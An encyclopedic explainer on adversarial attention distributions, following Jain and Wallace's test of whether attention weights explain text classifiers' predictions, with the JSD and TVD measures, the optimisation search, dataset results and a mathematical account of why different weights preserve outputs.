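# Adversarial attention distributions: different attention weights that leave a model's prediction unchanged

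## Attention weights and the idea that they explain a prediction

An adversarial attention distribution is a set of attention weights that differs as much as possible from the weights a neural network computed for some input, yet leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, one for each position in the input, that sum to one. The network uses them to average a sequence of vectors into a single vector. Many researchers had displayed these weights as explanations, taking a large weight on a word to mean that the word mattered to the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) introduced adversarial attention distributions to test that view.

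### The attention classifier

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and produced the translation from that, and their quality fell as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. This raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

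Jain and Wallace studied a simpler network built from the same parts. They trained it to sort texts into two classes (positive and negative film reviews, for instance), to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For an input of $T$ words it works like this:

1. An embedding table turns the word at each position $t$ into a vector of numbers.
2. An encoder reads these vectors in order and produces a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of length $m$, for every position. The main encoder in the experiments is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.
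3. A scoring function gives each hidden state a single number $s_t$. The additive version, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, is $s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. The query $Q$ is a vector that stands for whatever the text has to be compared with, such as the question. The scaled dot-product version is $s_t = h_t \cdot Q / \sqrt{m}$.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: $\alpha_t = e^{s_t} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.
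5. The network forms the context vector, $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.
6. An output layer computes the prediction $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\theta$ is learned and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They used an equivalent BiLSTM classifier and called the normally trained version the base model.

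The output layer receives nothing about the text except $h_\alpha$, which is not true of every attention model. In the network from *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, the last hidden state also reached the output by a route that bypassed the attention weights, so Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) warned that the weights needed to be interpreted with care.

### What a hidden state contains

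An LSTM (long short-term memory network) computes its state at each position from the current word's embedding and what it carried over from the previous position. Learned gates control how much of the old content it keeps. The state at the tenth word therefore depends on that word and the nine before it. A BiLSTM runs a second LSTM from the end of the text to the beginning and joins the two states at each position, so the resulting $h_t$ depends on every word in the input.

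Bahdanau and colleagues wanted the vector at each word to summarise both the preceding and the following words, and they expected nearby words to dominate because recurrent networks represent recent inputs better. The state at "good" in "not good" can then encode the negation, which a classifier needs. But this also means that $\alpha_t$ is a weight on $h_t$, not on the word at position $t$. If 80% of the weight falls on "waste", 80% of the average comes from the state at "waste", which may depend a good deal on words in an earlier clause.

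In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) had already argued that recurrence in the hidden states hinders interpretation of ordinary attention. Their system predicted heart failure from patients' records of past visits. It used recurrent networks to compute the weights, but applied those weights to plain embeddings of each visit, which contained nothing from other visits. With the weights held fixed, the score behind a prediction splits exactly into a sum with one term for each medical code in the record. The BiLSTM classifier's score can't be split by word in this way. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained a version with an "average" encoder, in which $h_t$ comes from the embedding of word $t$ alone.

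### Heat maps as reasons

People began interpreting attention weights in machine translation, where the practice had some justification. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the bright cells ran in reverse order across the phrase, matching French word order. A bilingual reader can check such a plot because she knows which word translates which.

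Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs". A sentiment classifier has no such word-to-word alignment. Jain and Wallace quote the claim as the common view in the field but leave out the qualification.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, coloured the words of restaurant reviews by attention weight. Words like "delicious" and "terrible" got strong colours, and they wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification. They also found that "good" tended to get low weights in one-star reviews and higher ones as the rating rose, with the reverse for "bad", so the weights vary sensibly with context.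 The plots don't show whether other weights would have changed the prediction.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because the network already computes them, and because they sum to one and so look like shares of responsibility for the prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that the weights form an explicit map over words that looks similar to human reading patterns, whereas recurrent states are opaque.

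Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, stated the implied claim that if item $i$ receives more attention than item $j$, then $i$ was more important to the output. Applied to words, the claim requires that the attention weight reflect the importance of the hidden state, and that the importance of the hidden state reflect that of the word. Serrano and Smith tested only the first requirement, which they considered the lowest standard that attention might meet. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the classification layer. Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item did. But in the vast majority of documents, removing the top item did not change the predicted class, even in models that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. They concluded that attention weights are only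 noisy predictors of importance.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

This dispute involves two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. The usual source for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

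Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, that may be the worst possible outcome. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with those highlights than without them, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decision.

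Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained an attention network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. For 100 predicted codes, they showed a physician the snippet with the largest attention weight next to snippets from three other methods, without naming the methods. The physician marked 46 of the attention snippets as informative and 22 as highly informative. Another method, which picked the snippet whose wording best matched the official description of the code, scored 48 and 20, helped by the researchers dropping the cases in which it found no match. This method scored about as well without using the attention network, so the physician's ratings measure plausibility, meaning how well a snippet justifies the code, and cannot show which words the network relied on.

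Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a testable claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision. They want faithfulness to be measured by degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly to compare the explanation with it. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists attention weights among the methods for scoring the importance of words. Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers relying on proxies that rest on different assumptions.

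### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Any test of how changing the attention weights affects the output must measure both how far the weights moved and how far the prediction moved. Jain and Wallace used a different measure for each, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same two measures.

For predictions they used total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two output distributions:

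$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

A binary classifier outputs one probability $p$, which gives the two-class distribution $(p, 1-p)$. If $p$ changes to $q$, the probability of each class changes by $|p - q|$, and half the sum of the two changes is also $|p - q|$. TVD for such a classifier is therefore the absolute change in probability, so a move from 0.90 to 0.88 is a TVD of 0.02.

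For attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\alpha \,\|\, \beta] = \sum_t \alpha_t \ln \frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, but it depends on their order. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.368, and in the other direction 0.511. It also becomes infinite if $\beta$ is zero at a position where $\alpha$ is not. JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

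$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha \,\|\, \mu] + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\beta \,\|\, \mu], \qquad \mu = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

Suppose the attention weights on a two-word text change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The average of the two distributions is (0.5, 0.5). The first KL term is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.368$, and the second is equal by symmetry, so the JSD is 0.368. The maximum JSD is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for a text of any length, and two distributions reach it only when no position has weight in both. Swapping the two weights completely reverses the heat map but yields only a little over half the maximum, so a JSD of 0.6 or more indicates a larger difference than this reversal.

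Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores the words' meanings and positions. Moving weight from "terrible" to "awful" changes the JSD as much as moving the same weight from "terrible" to a comma.

### Two properties to expect of faithful weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce correspondingly different predictions.

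They tested the first with two measures. One was the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which is the TVD between the predictions with and without the word. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews from the IMDB website, the BiLSTM's weights had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the average for gradients was about 0.1. With the average encoder, whose hidden states contain nothing from neighbouring words, the average for gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets.

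Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a gold standard. Many irrelevant words ranked in arbitrary order could also lower $\tau$, but this noise should then lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out too. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the attention weights on every dataset except the sentence-inference one. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and instead criticized the test of the second property.

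Jain and Wallace illustrate that second property with a negative film review. The BiLSTM gave it a score of 0.01, where 0 is fully negative, and a heat map of the attention weights highlights the word "waste", which seems a very good reason for the score. They then found other weights that highlight "was" instead, and with the rest of the network unchanged, the score was still 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

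The test generalises this example by keeping the trained network and its hidden states fixed and searching for attention weights that are as far as possible from the original ones in JSD but change the prediction by no more than a small TVD. If such weights exist, their heat map would highlight different words for practically the same prediction, and the output alone gives no reason to prefer the original map.

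## Searching for different weights that give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace ran their search separately on every text in their test sets. They changed only the attention weights, so any change in the prediction had to come from the weights. They also tried a cruder test, shuffling the original weights at random instead of searching.

### The per-input search

For a single text, the per-input search has five steps:

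1. The trained network processes the text once. This gives the hidden states $h_t$, the original attention weights, written $\hat\alpha$, and the original prediction.
2. The scoring function that produced $\hat\alpha$ drops out. In its place come $k$ new attention distributions, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, whose weights can take any non-negative values that sum to one.
3. Each new distribution averages the stored hidden states into a new context vector, and the output layer turns that vector into a prediction.
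4. An optimiser adjusts the new weights, little by little, to move them further from $\hat\alpha$ while holding each prediction close to the original one.
5. When the optimiser stops, the search keeps the distributions whose predictions are close enough to the original and records the largest distance from $\hat\alpha$ among them.

Write $\hat y(x, \alpha)$ for the prediction on text $x$ with attention weights $\alpha$. The problem is then to maximise a quantity $f$ subject to a limit on how far each prediction may move:

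$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big]$$

The first sum grows as the new distributions move away from the original weights. The second grows as they move away from each other, because Jain and Wallace wanted $k$ varied alternative heat maps. The first sum can affect the total much more. With $k = 5$, it can reach $5 \times 0.693 = 3.47$, while the second covers ten pairs and is divided by 20, so it can't exceed 0.35.

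The search does not use the scoring function after the first step, so it can return weights that the trained network would never compute for any text. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the trained attention module, and critics later made this a main objection to the method.

### How close the prediction has to stay

The limit $\varepsilon$ determines what counts as the same prediction. Jain and Wallace set it to 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The limit is larger for question answering because those models spread their probability over many possible answers, and small changes to each one add up. If a model chooses among 100 answers and the probability of each changes by only 0.001, the TVD is already $\frac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.001 = 0.05$.

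A limit of 0.01 is strict for a sentiment classifier, but it is much stricter for uncertain predictions than for confident ones. The output layer computes a score and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.50 corresponds to a score of 0, and to keep the probability between 0.49 and 0.51, the score must stay between −0.04 and 0.04. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.60. From there, the probability can rise to 0.02, which allows the score to rise to −3.89, or fall any distance towards zero, which allows any lower score. So when a classifier is almost certain that a review is negative, the search can change the context vector a good deal before it reaches the limit.

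### The penalty and its sign

Jain and Wallace optimised the weights with Adam, a gradient-based method that researchers normally use to train a network's parameters. Adam can't enforce a hard limit on its own, so they replaced the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. The form that makes sense is

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \; f - \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\Big(0,\; \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(x,\alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)\big] - \varepsilon\Big), \qquad \lambda = 500$$

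A prediction within $\varepsilon$ of the original incurs no penalty, and beyond $\varepsilon$ the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. With $k = 5$, a distribution whose prediction exceeds the limit by 0.01 incurs a penalty of $\frac{500}{5} \times 0.01 = 1$. Any one distribution can add at most 0.83 to $f$, so the penalty for even this small excess outweighs any possible gain.

The published formula adds the penalty, although Jain and Wallace describe the procedure as a maximisation. Taken literally, it would favour weights that change the prediction as much as possible. Moving all the predictions from 0.01 to 0.99 would add $500 \times (0.98 - 0.01) = 485$ to the objective, while the JSD terms for $k = 5$ could add at most 3.8. But for the eight texts with adversarial heat maps in Jain and Wallace's appendix, the predictions moved by only 0.001 to 0.006, so the penalty must have lowered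 the objective. Optimisation software usually minimises a loss, which here would be $-f$ plus the penalty, so the plus sign may be left over from that version.

### The score for each text

A penalty discourages large changes in the prediction but doesn't rule them out, so Jain and Wallace checked each distribution again at the end. Their score for a text, the ε-max JSD, is the largest JSD among the distributions that pass:

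$$\varepsilon\text{-max JSD} = \max_i \; \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y^{(i)}, \hat y) \le \varepsilon\big] \cdot \mathrm{JSD}\big[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha\big]$$

Here $\hat y^{(i)}$ is the prediction with weights $\alpha^{(i)}$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a review has an original prediction of 0.010 and the search returns two distributions. One has a JSD of 0.62 and a prediction of 0.014, and the other has a JSD of 0.66 and a prediction of 0.030. The second prediction differs from the original by 0.020, which exceeds the limit, so the review's score is 0.62. If no distribution stays within the limit, the score is zero.

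The ε-max JSD found by the search is a lower bound on how far the weights could move. JSD is a convex function of the new weights, and an optimiser maximising a convex function can stop at a local peak well below the highest one. Anyone can confirm a score of 0.65 by putting the weights that produced it into the network, but a score of 0.10 shows only that the search found nothing further away.

Jain and Wallace also suggested reporting the ε-max JSD next to a heat map, as a measure of how different the map could have been for the same output.

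### Random permutations

For the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned the original weights among the positions in the text. They did this 100 times per text and took the median TVD from the original prediction. A shuffled heat map has as many bright and dim words as the original, but in different places.

This test complements the search because it involves no optimisation. The search might find a rare combination of weights that happens to cancel out, whereas the median change over random shuffles gives some indication of whether most other weights would also preserve the prediction. In the negative film review where the search moved the highlight from "waste" to "was", the median change over the 100 shuffles was 0.006, so at least half of them left the score within 0.006 of the original 0.01.

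Shuffling is a weak test when the weights are nearly equal, because exchanging them barely changes the heat map or the prediction. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in the prediction against the largest original weight. Texts with one dominant weight are the most informative, because a random shuffle almost always moves that weight to another word. In a review of 179 words, it would stay in place about once in 179 shuffles.

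### Texts and encoders

Jain and Wallace applied both tests to seven classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one sentence-inference task. The last column of the table gives F1 for classification, accuracy for question answering and micro-averaged F1 for sentence inference, each with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Test inputs | Average length in tokens | Test score |
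|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,725 | 19 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | Whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 4,356 | 179 | 0.88 |
| ADR Tweets | Whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction | 4,123 | 20 | 0.61 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Whether a post is about hockey or baseball | 334 | 115 | 0.94 |
| AG News | Whether an article is world or business news | 3,800 | 36 | 0.96 |
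| Diabetes | Whether a hospital discharge summary has the code for diabetes | 1,614 | 1,858 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | Whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic | 1,262 | 2,188 | 0.92 |
| CNN | Which person, place or organisation in a news article fills a gap in a question | 3,198 | 761 | 0.64 |
| bAbI, tasks 1, 2 and 3 | The answer to a question that depends on one, two or three facts in a short artificial story | 1,000 each | 8, 67 and 421 | 1.0, 0.48 and 0.62 |
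| SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 9,824 | 14 | 0.78 |

Some of these models are poor. The one for the second bAbI task answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. The search is still valid, because a heat map is supposed to explain what the model did, whether or not the answer was right. But low accuracy makes it harder to judge by eye whether the original heat map was sensible.

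Besides the BiLSTM and the "average" encoder, Jain and Wallace trained the classifiers with a convolutional encoder. It applies learned filters to windows of one, three, five and seven words, so a hidden state depends on at most three words on either side. They ran the models with both additive and scaled dot-product attention and found comparable results.

### How far the weights could move

For many texts, the search came close to the maximum JSD of 0.69. Jain and Wallace present the scores as histograms and don't report what share of texts scored above a particular JSD. For most datasets, a large part of the distribution lies towards the upper end, with both the BiLSTM and the convolutional encoder.

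Jain and Wallace tested whether the search is harder when the original weights are concentrated on a single word. If the network puts 90% of the weight on "waste", the context vector consists almost entirely of the hidden state at "waste", so one would expect replacing it to change the output. They grouped the texts by their largest original weight, in bands of 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. The ε-max JSD tended to fall as the largest weight rose, but only weakly. In every dataset, quite different weights gave practically the same output for many texts with a dominant word.

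The shuffling test led to a similar result. In many texts, the maximum attention weight was large, but shuffling the weights produced only a small median change in the prediction. These cases matter most for the use of attention as explanation, because readers are most inclined to take a word as the reason for a prediction when it is the one bright word in a heat map. An even heat map doesn't single out any word, so there is no strong claim for a test to contradict.

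The review with "waste" is such a case. The word "was" occurs twice in it, in "i was asking myself" and in "if there was anything worth". Nobody would give "was" as the reason for a bad review, but the hidden state at either position depends on the whole text, including the complaint around it and the phrase "what a waste of time" further on. The output layer can therefore receive much the same information from the state at "was" as from the state at "waste", which fits the observation that random shuffles hardly changed the score. The example is thus evidence against reading a weight as the importance of a word, but it doesn't show that the output layer relied on the meaning of "was".

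### Positive diabetes cases

Jain and Wallace found a clear exception in the hospital records. When the model predicted that a discharge summary had the diabetes code, randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search usually found only weights with a low JSD. The search found weights with a high JSD when the model predicted no diabetes.

Jain and Wallace suggest that this happens because a few words are enough to determine the prediction. A word like "diabetic" almost guarantees the diabetes code. A summary of nearly 2,000 tokens may contain only a handful of such words, and if the weight moves away from them, the evidence doesn't reach the output layer and the predicted probability drops. The summary of a patient without diabetes has no corresponding word, so the model can average almost any set of positions and still predict "no".

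The two tests support each other. A low ε-max JSD could result from the optimiser stopping too early, but the random shuffles don't depend on the optimiser, and they also disrupted the positive predictions. So the weights seem to affect the output for these texts, and a heat map that highlights "diabetic" is a reasonable account of where the evidence was.

Jain and Wallace call this behaviour an exception to the rule. But they used the same kind of network for every classification task, so the difference probably comes from the data. Whether other weights can replace the original ones seems to depend on how many positions in a text carry evidence for the prediction, which can vary within a single dataset. About four fifths of the summaries in the diabetes test set don't have the code, so a histogram that combined the two classes would have shown mostly high scores and hidden the positive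 cases. Jain and Wallace could see the difference because they plotted each predicted class separately.

### Agreement with gradients under different encoders

The search doesn't show whether the original weights at least ranked the words well. The comparison with gradients gives some evidence on this, but the results differed greatly between encoders. On IMDB, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 with the BiLSTM and about 0.65 with the averaging encoder. The definition of the gradient measure explains much of this gap.

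The network receives each word as a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, where the entry for the actual word is 1 and all others are 0. The gradient measure $g_t$ is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that one entry, with the attention weights held fixed. Write $x_t$ for the entry at position $t$, and $\sigma'$ for the slope of the output function. For a binary classifier with the averaging encoder, $x_t$ affects only $h_t$, so

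$$g_t = \left| \sigma' \cdot \alpha_t \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is the same for every word and has no effect on the ranking. That leaves the attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplied by a term for how strongly the word affects its own hidden state in the direction that matters to the output. The attention weight is thus a direct factor of the quantity that Jain and Wallace compare it with, and a fairly high correlation is to be expected. With the BiLSTM, the word at position $t$ affects the hidden states at all positions $s$:

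$$g_t = \left| \sigma' \sum_{s} \alpha_s \; \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \right|$$

The weight at position $t$ is now one of many in the sum. A word with almost no attention can have a large gradient because it changes the states at positions that do receive attention. The correlation of 0.65 is weak evidence that attention explains the simpler model well, since the formula partly guarantees the correlation. The drop to 0.37 is more informative, and is what one would expect if the BiLSTM spreads information about each word over many positions.

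Jain and Wallace also tested for each text whether the correlation differed significantly from zero. It did for around half of the SST sentences, which average 19 tokens, and for all of the discharge summaries, which have about 2,000. With 2,000 ranked words, even a modest correlation is easy to distinguish from chance, so this doesn't mean that attention is a better guide to the summaries. The average correlations for the diabetes task were only between 0.3 and 0.4. Jain and Wallace noted that attention behaves most intuitively where single words indicate the answer. In sentiment and sentence inference, the label depends on the text in more complicated ways, and these are the tasks where people would most need an explanation.

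A rank correlation over a whole text may also be the wrong test for a heat map, because readers look at the few brightest words and ignore the order of the rest. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention and gradients agree on those few words. Neely and Schouten (2020) tested this in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*. They first repeated the correlation experiment on SST and IMDB with their own code and got somewhat lower averages, from 0.19 to 0.32 for gradients. They then replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a function that gives many words a weight of exactly zero, and compared only the top k words in the rankings, where k is the number of words with non-zero weights. With additive attention, the average correlation with gradients rose to between 0.72 and 0.83.

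The improvement was large, but it depended on the type of attention. With scaled dot-product attention, the averages were 0.65 and 0.48 for the two classes of IMDB reviews, but only 0.26 and 0.03 for the two classes of SST sentences. Restricting the comparison to the top words also did little for the ordinary softmax weights that Jain and Wallace had used, with averages between 0.31 and 0.42 under additive attention. Noise among unimportant words therefore can't fully explain the low correlations in the original experiment. Neely and Schouten did not repeat the adversarial search, which they thought Wiegreffe and Pinter had already examined sufficiently. They judged Jain and Wallace's released code complete and working, but poorly documented and hard to follow.

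### Large JSD between similar explanations

The question-answering examples in Jain and Wallace's appendix show how two heat maps can have nearly the maximum JSD and still give a reader the same reason for a prediction. The argument from adversarial weights, however, depends on the assumption that a large JSD means a different explanation.

In the first bAbI task, the model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and must answer "Where is Sandra?". The original weights highlight the second "garden", where Sandra went, while the adversarial weights highlight the first, where John went, and the output changes by 0.003. Chaszczewicz (2023) uses this example in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a critical review of explanation methods, and describes the newly highlighted word as irrelevant to the question.

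That is correct if the heat map is supposed to show which sentence supports the answer, because John's journey is not evidence about Sandra. But both maps highlight the word "garden", which is the answer, so they agree completely if the heat map is supposed to show which word the model selected. They still differ by JSD because the two occurrences of "garden" are at different positions.

The output could have stayed the same for at least two reasons. The output layer may respond to any hidden state at the word "garden", in which case the adversarial weights worked only because John went to the same place as Sandra. Or the hidden state at the first "garden" may already contain information about Sandra, since the BiLSTM also reads the text backward and reaches her sentence before John's. Changing the story so that John goes to the kitchen would distinguish these explanations. If the same shift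 of attention then changed the answer to "kitchen", the two original attention maps differed in a way that can affect the prediction, and the repeated word had hidden this. If the answer remained "garden", the hidden states at both positions contained the information about Sandra needed for the prediction.

The CNN example is similar. The news article is about an education minister who noticed a surveillance camera pointed at a shop's changing room. The dataset replaces names with numbered labels, and the model must identify which label belongs to the minister in the question. The original weights highlight the minister's label in the sentence about the visit to the shop. The adversarial weights appear to highlight the same label in a later sentence, about the investigation that followed the minister's accusation. The output changes by 0.005. A reader would conclude from either map that the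 model picked out the minister, and would learn little from knowing that it could have done so at another mention.

Because of examples like these, a histogram of JSD scores combines cases in which the heat map highlights a different reason for the prediction with cases in which it highlights the same reason at another position. The result for "waste" and "was" is of the first kind, since no reader would accept the two words as the same reason. The scores can't separate the two kinds, so the share of texts with a high ε-max JSD is an upper estimate of the share for which the search found a different explanation. Texts that repeat key words or use synonyms for them are the most likely to inflate this estimate. For example, an IMDB review may call a film "boring" in one sentence and "dull" in another, and a news article may name the same person a dozen times.

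A high score can also arise when the original heat map did not highlight any particular word. Suppose the network gives every word of a 179-word review the same weight, and the adversarial distribution puts all of its weight on one word. The JSD between the two is 0.68, very close to the maximum. For a 19-word sentence it is 0.59. Such a score could be mistaken for evidence that the search had overturned the original explanation, even though the original weights favored no word. Texts with a dominant original weight avoid this problem, so the weak relationship between the largest weight and the ε-max JSD is better evidence against heat maps than the overall histograms are.

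## Why different weights can give the same prediction

In a two-class classifier, the attention weights affect the prediction only through a weighted average of the scores the output layer would give each hidden state alone. Many sets of weights produce the same average, which is why the search so often succeeds. Whether any of these sets differs greatly from the original depends on the scores.

### The prediction as a weighted average

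The output layer multiplies the context vector by $\theta$ and usually adds a constant $b$. The result is the logit, which the function $\sigma$ converts into a probability. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrote this calculation. Because the attention weights sum to one, the output layer could just as well process each hidden state separately and average the results afterwards:

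$$z = \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b) = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t$$

The per-token logit $z_t$ is the logit that the classifier would produce if all the attention were on position $t$. For a three-word text with per-token logits of −5, −1 and 1 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier's logit is $-3.0 - 0.3 + 0.1 = -3.2$, which $\sigma$ converts into a probability of 0.04.

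Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, derived the same decomposition and called the per-token logit a polarity score. An attention heat map shows the weights but not the polarity scores. Two equally bright words can therefore push the prediction in opposite directions, and a bright word can have the same polarity score as every other word in the text.

The decomposition is exact only because the output layer is linear up to the logit. If a network had a nonlinear layer between the context vector and the logit, the per-token logits would no longer average exactly to the final logit.

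### Counting the alternatives

For the output to stay exactly the same, the new weights must give the same weighted average of the per-token logits. That is one linear equation. The weights must also sum to one, which is a second. A text of $T$ tokens has $T$ weights, so $T - 2$ dimensions remain in which the weights can vary freely. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, that is 177 dimensions. (If all the per-token logits are equal, the first equation holds for any weights and $T - 1$ dimensions remain.)

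The three-word text has one free dimension. Its weights can move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.65, 0.15, 0.2) without changing the logit of −3.2. They can continue in that direction until the second weight reaches zero at (0.7, 0, 0.3), or move the opposite way until the third reaches zero at (0.55, 0.45, 0).

Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to the search. A binary classifier reduces the 179 positions of an average review to a single number, so they weren't surprised that other weights could produce the same number. But the number of free dimensions shows only that alternatives exist, not how far they are from the original weights. In the three-word text, the furthest weights that leave the output exactly unchanged have a JSD of only 0.13 from the original.

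With more classes, there is less freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output. With $C$ classes, the output depends on $C - 1$ differences between logits, so $T - C$ dimensions generally remain for $T$ tokens. Sentence inference has three classes and an average of 14 tokens, which leaves 11 dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that it was quite difficult to preserve the outputs by random shuffling for the CNN news questions, the most open-ended of the tasks. A transformer's attention head passes on a whole vector instead of one number, so the number of remaining dimensions depends on the size of that vector.

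### Why the search favours one or two words

In practice, the prediction is allowed to change by up to $\varepsilon$, so the logit can lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. For a three-word text, the possible attention distributions form a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one word, and each side divides the weight between two words. The limits on the logit are two parallel lines across the triangle, and the allowed weights lie in the strip between them.

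The allowed region is a polygon. Each of its corners is either a corner of the triangle that lies inside the strip, or a point where an edge of the strip crosses a side of the triangle. Each corner of the region therefore puts weight on only one or two words. The same holds for longer texts, because a corner in $T$ dimensions requires $T$ independent conditions to hold exactly. The fixed sum of the weights provides one condition and a limit on the logit can provide another, so at least $T - 2$ of the weights must be zero.

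The furthest allowed distribution is always at one of these corners, because JSD is convex. If a position has original weight $a$ and new weight $\beta$, the second derivative of its contribution to the JSD with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\frac{a}{2\beta(\beta + a)}$$

which is positive whenever $a$ and $\beta$ are. Suppose a new distribution is not at a corner. Then some straight line through it stays inside the region for a short distance both ways, and the JSD must rise in at least one of those directions. Following such lines leads to a corner in the end.

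This explains why an adversarial heat map tends to have one bright word. If all the new weight is on a single word, the JSD depends only on how much weight that word had originally:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{2}{1+a} + a \ln\frac{2a}{1+a} + (1-a)\ln 2\right]$$

Moving all the attention to one word gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original distribution of 0.055 if that word's original weight was 0.85, 0.593 if it was 0.05, and 0.689 if it was 0.001. The search therefore favours words with low original weights, as long as their per-token logits are within the limits. In a film review, these will often be words like "was". Only the unchanged output counts as evidence, because the odd choice of word is a product of the search objective.

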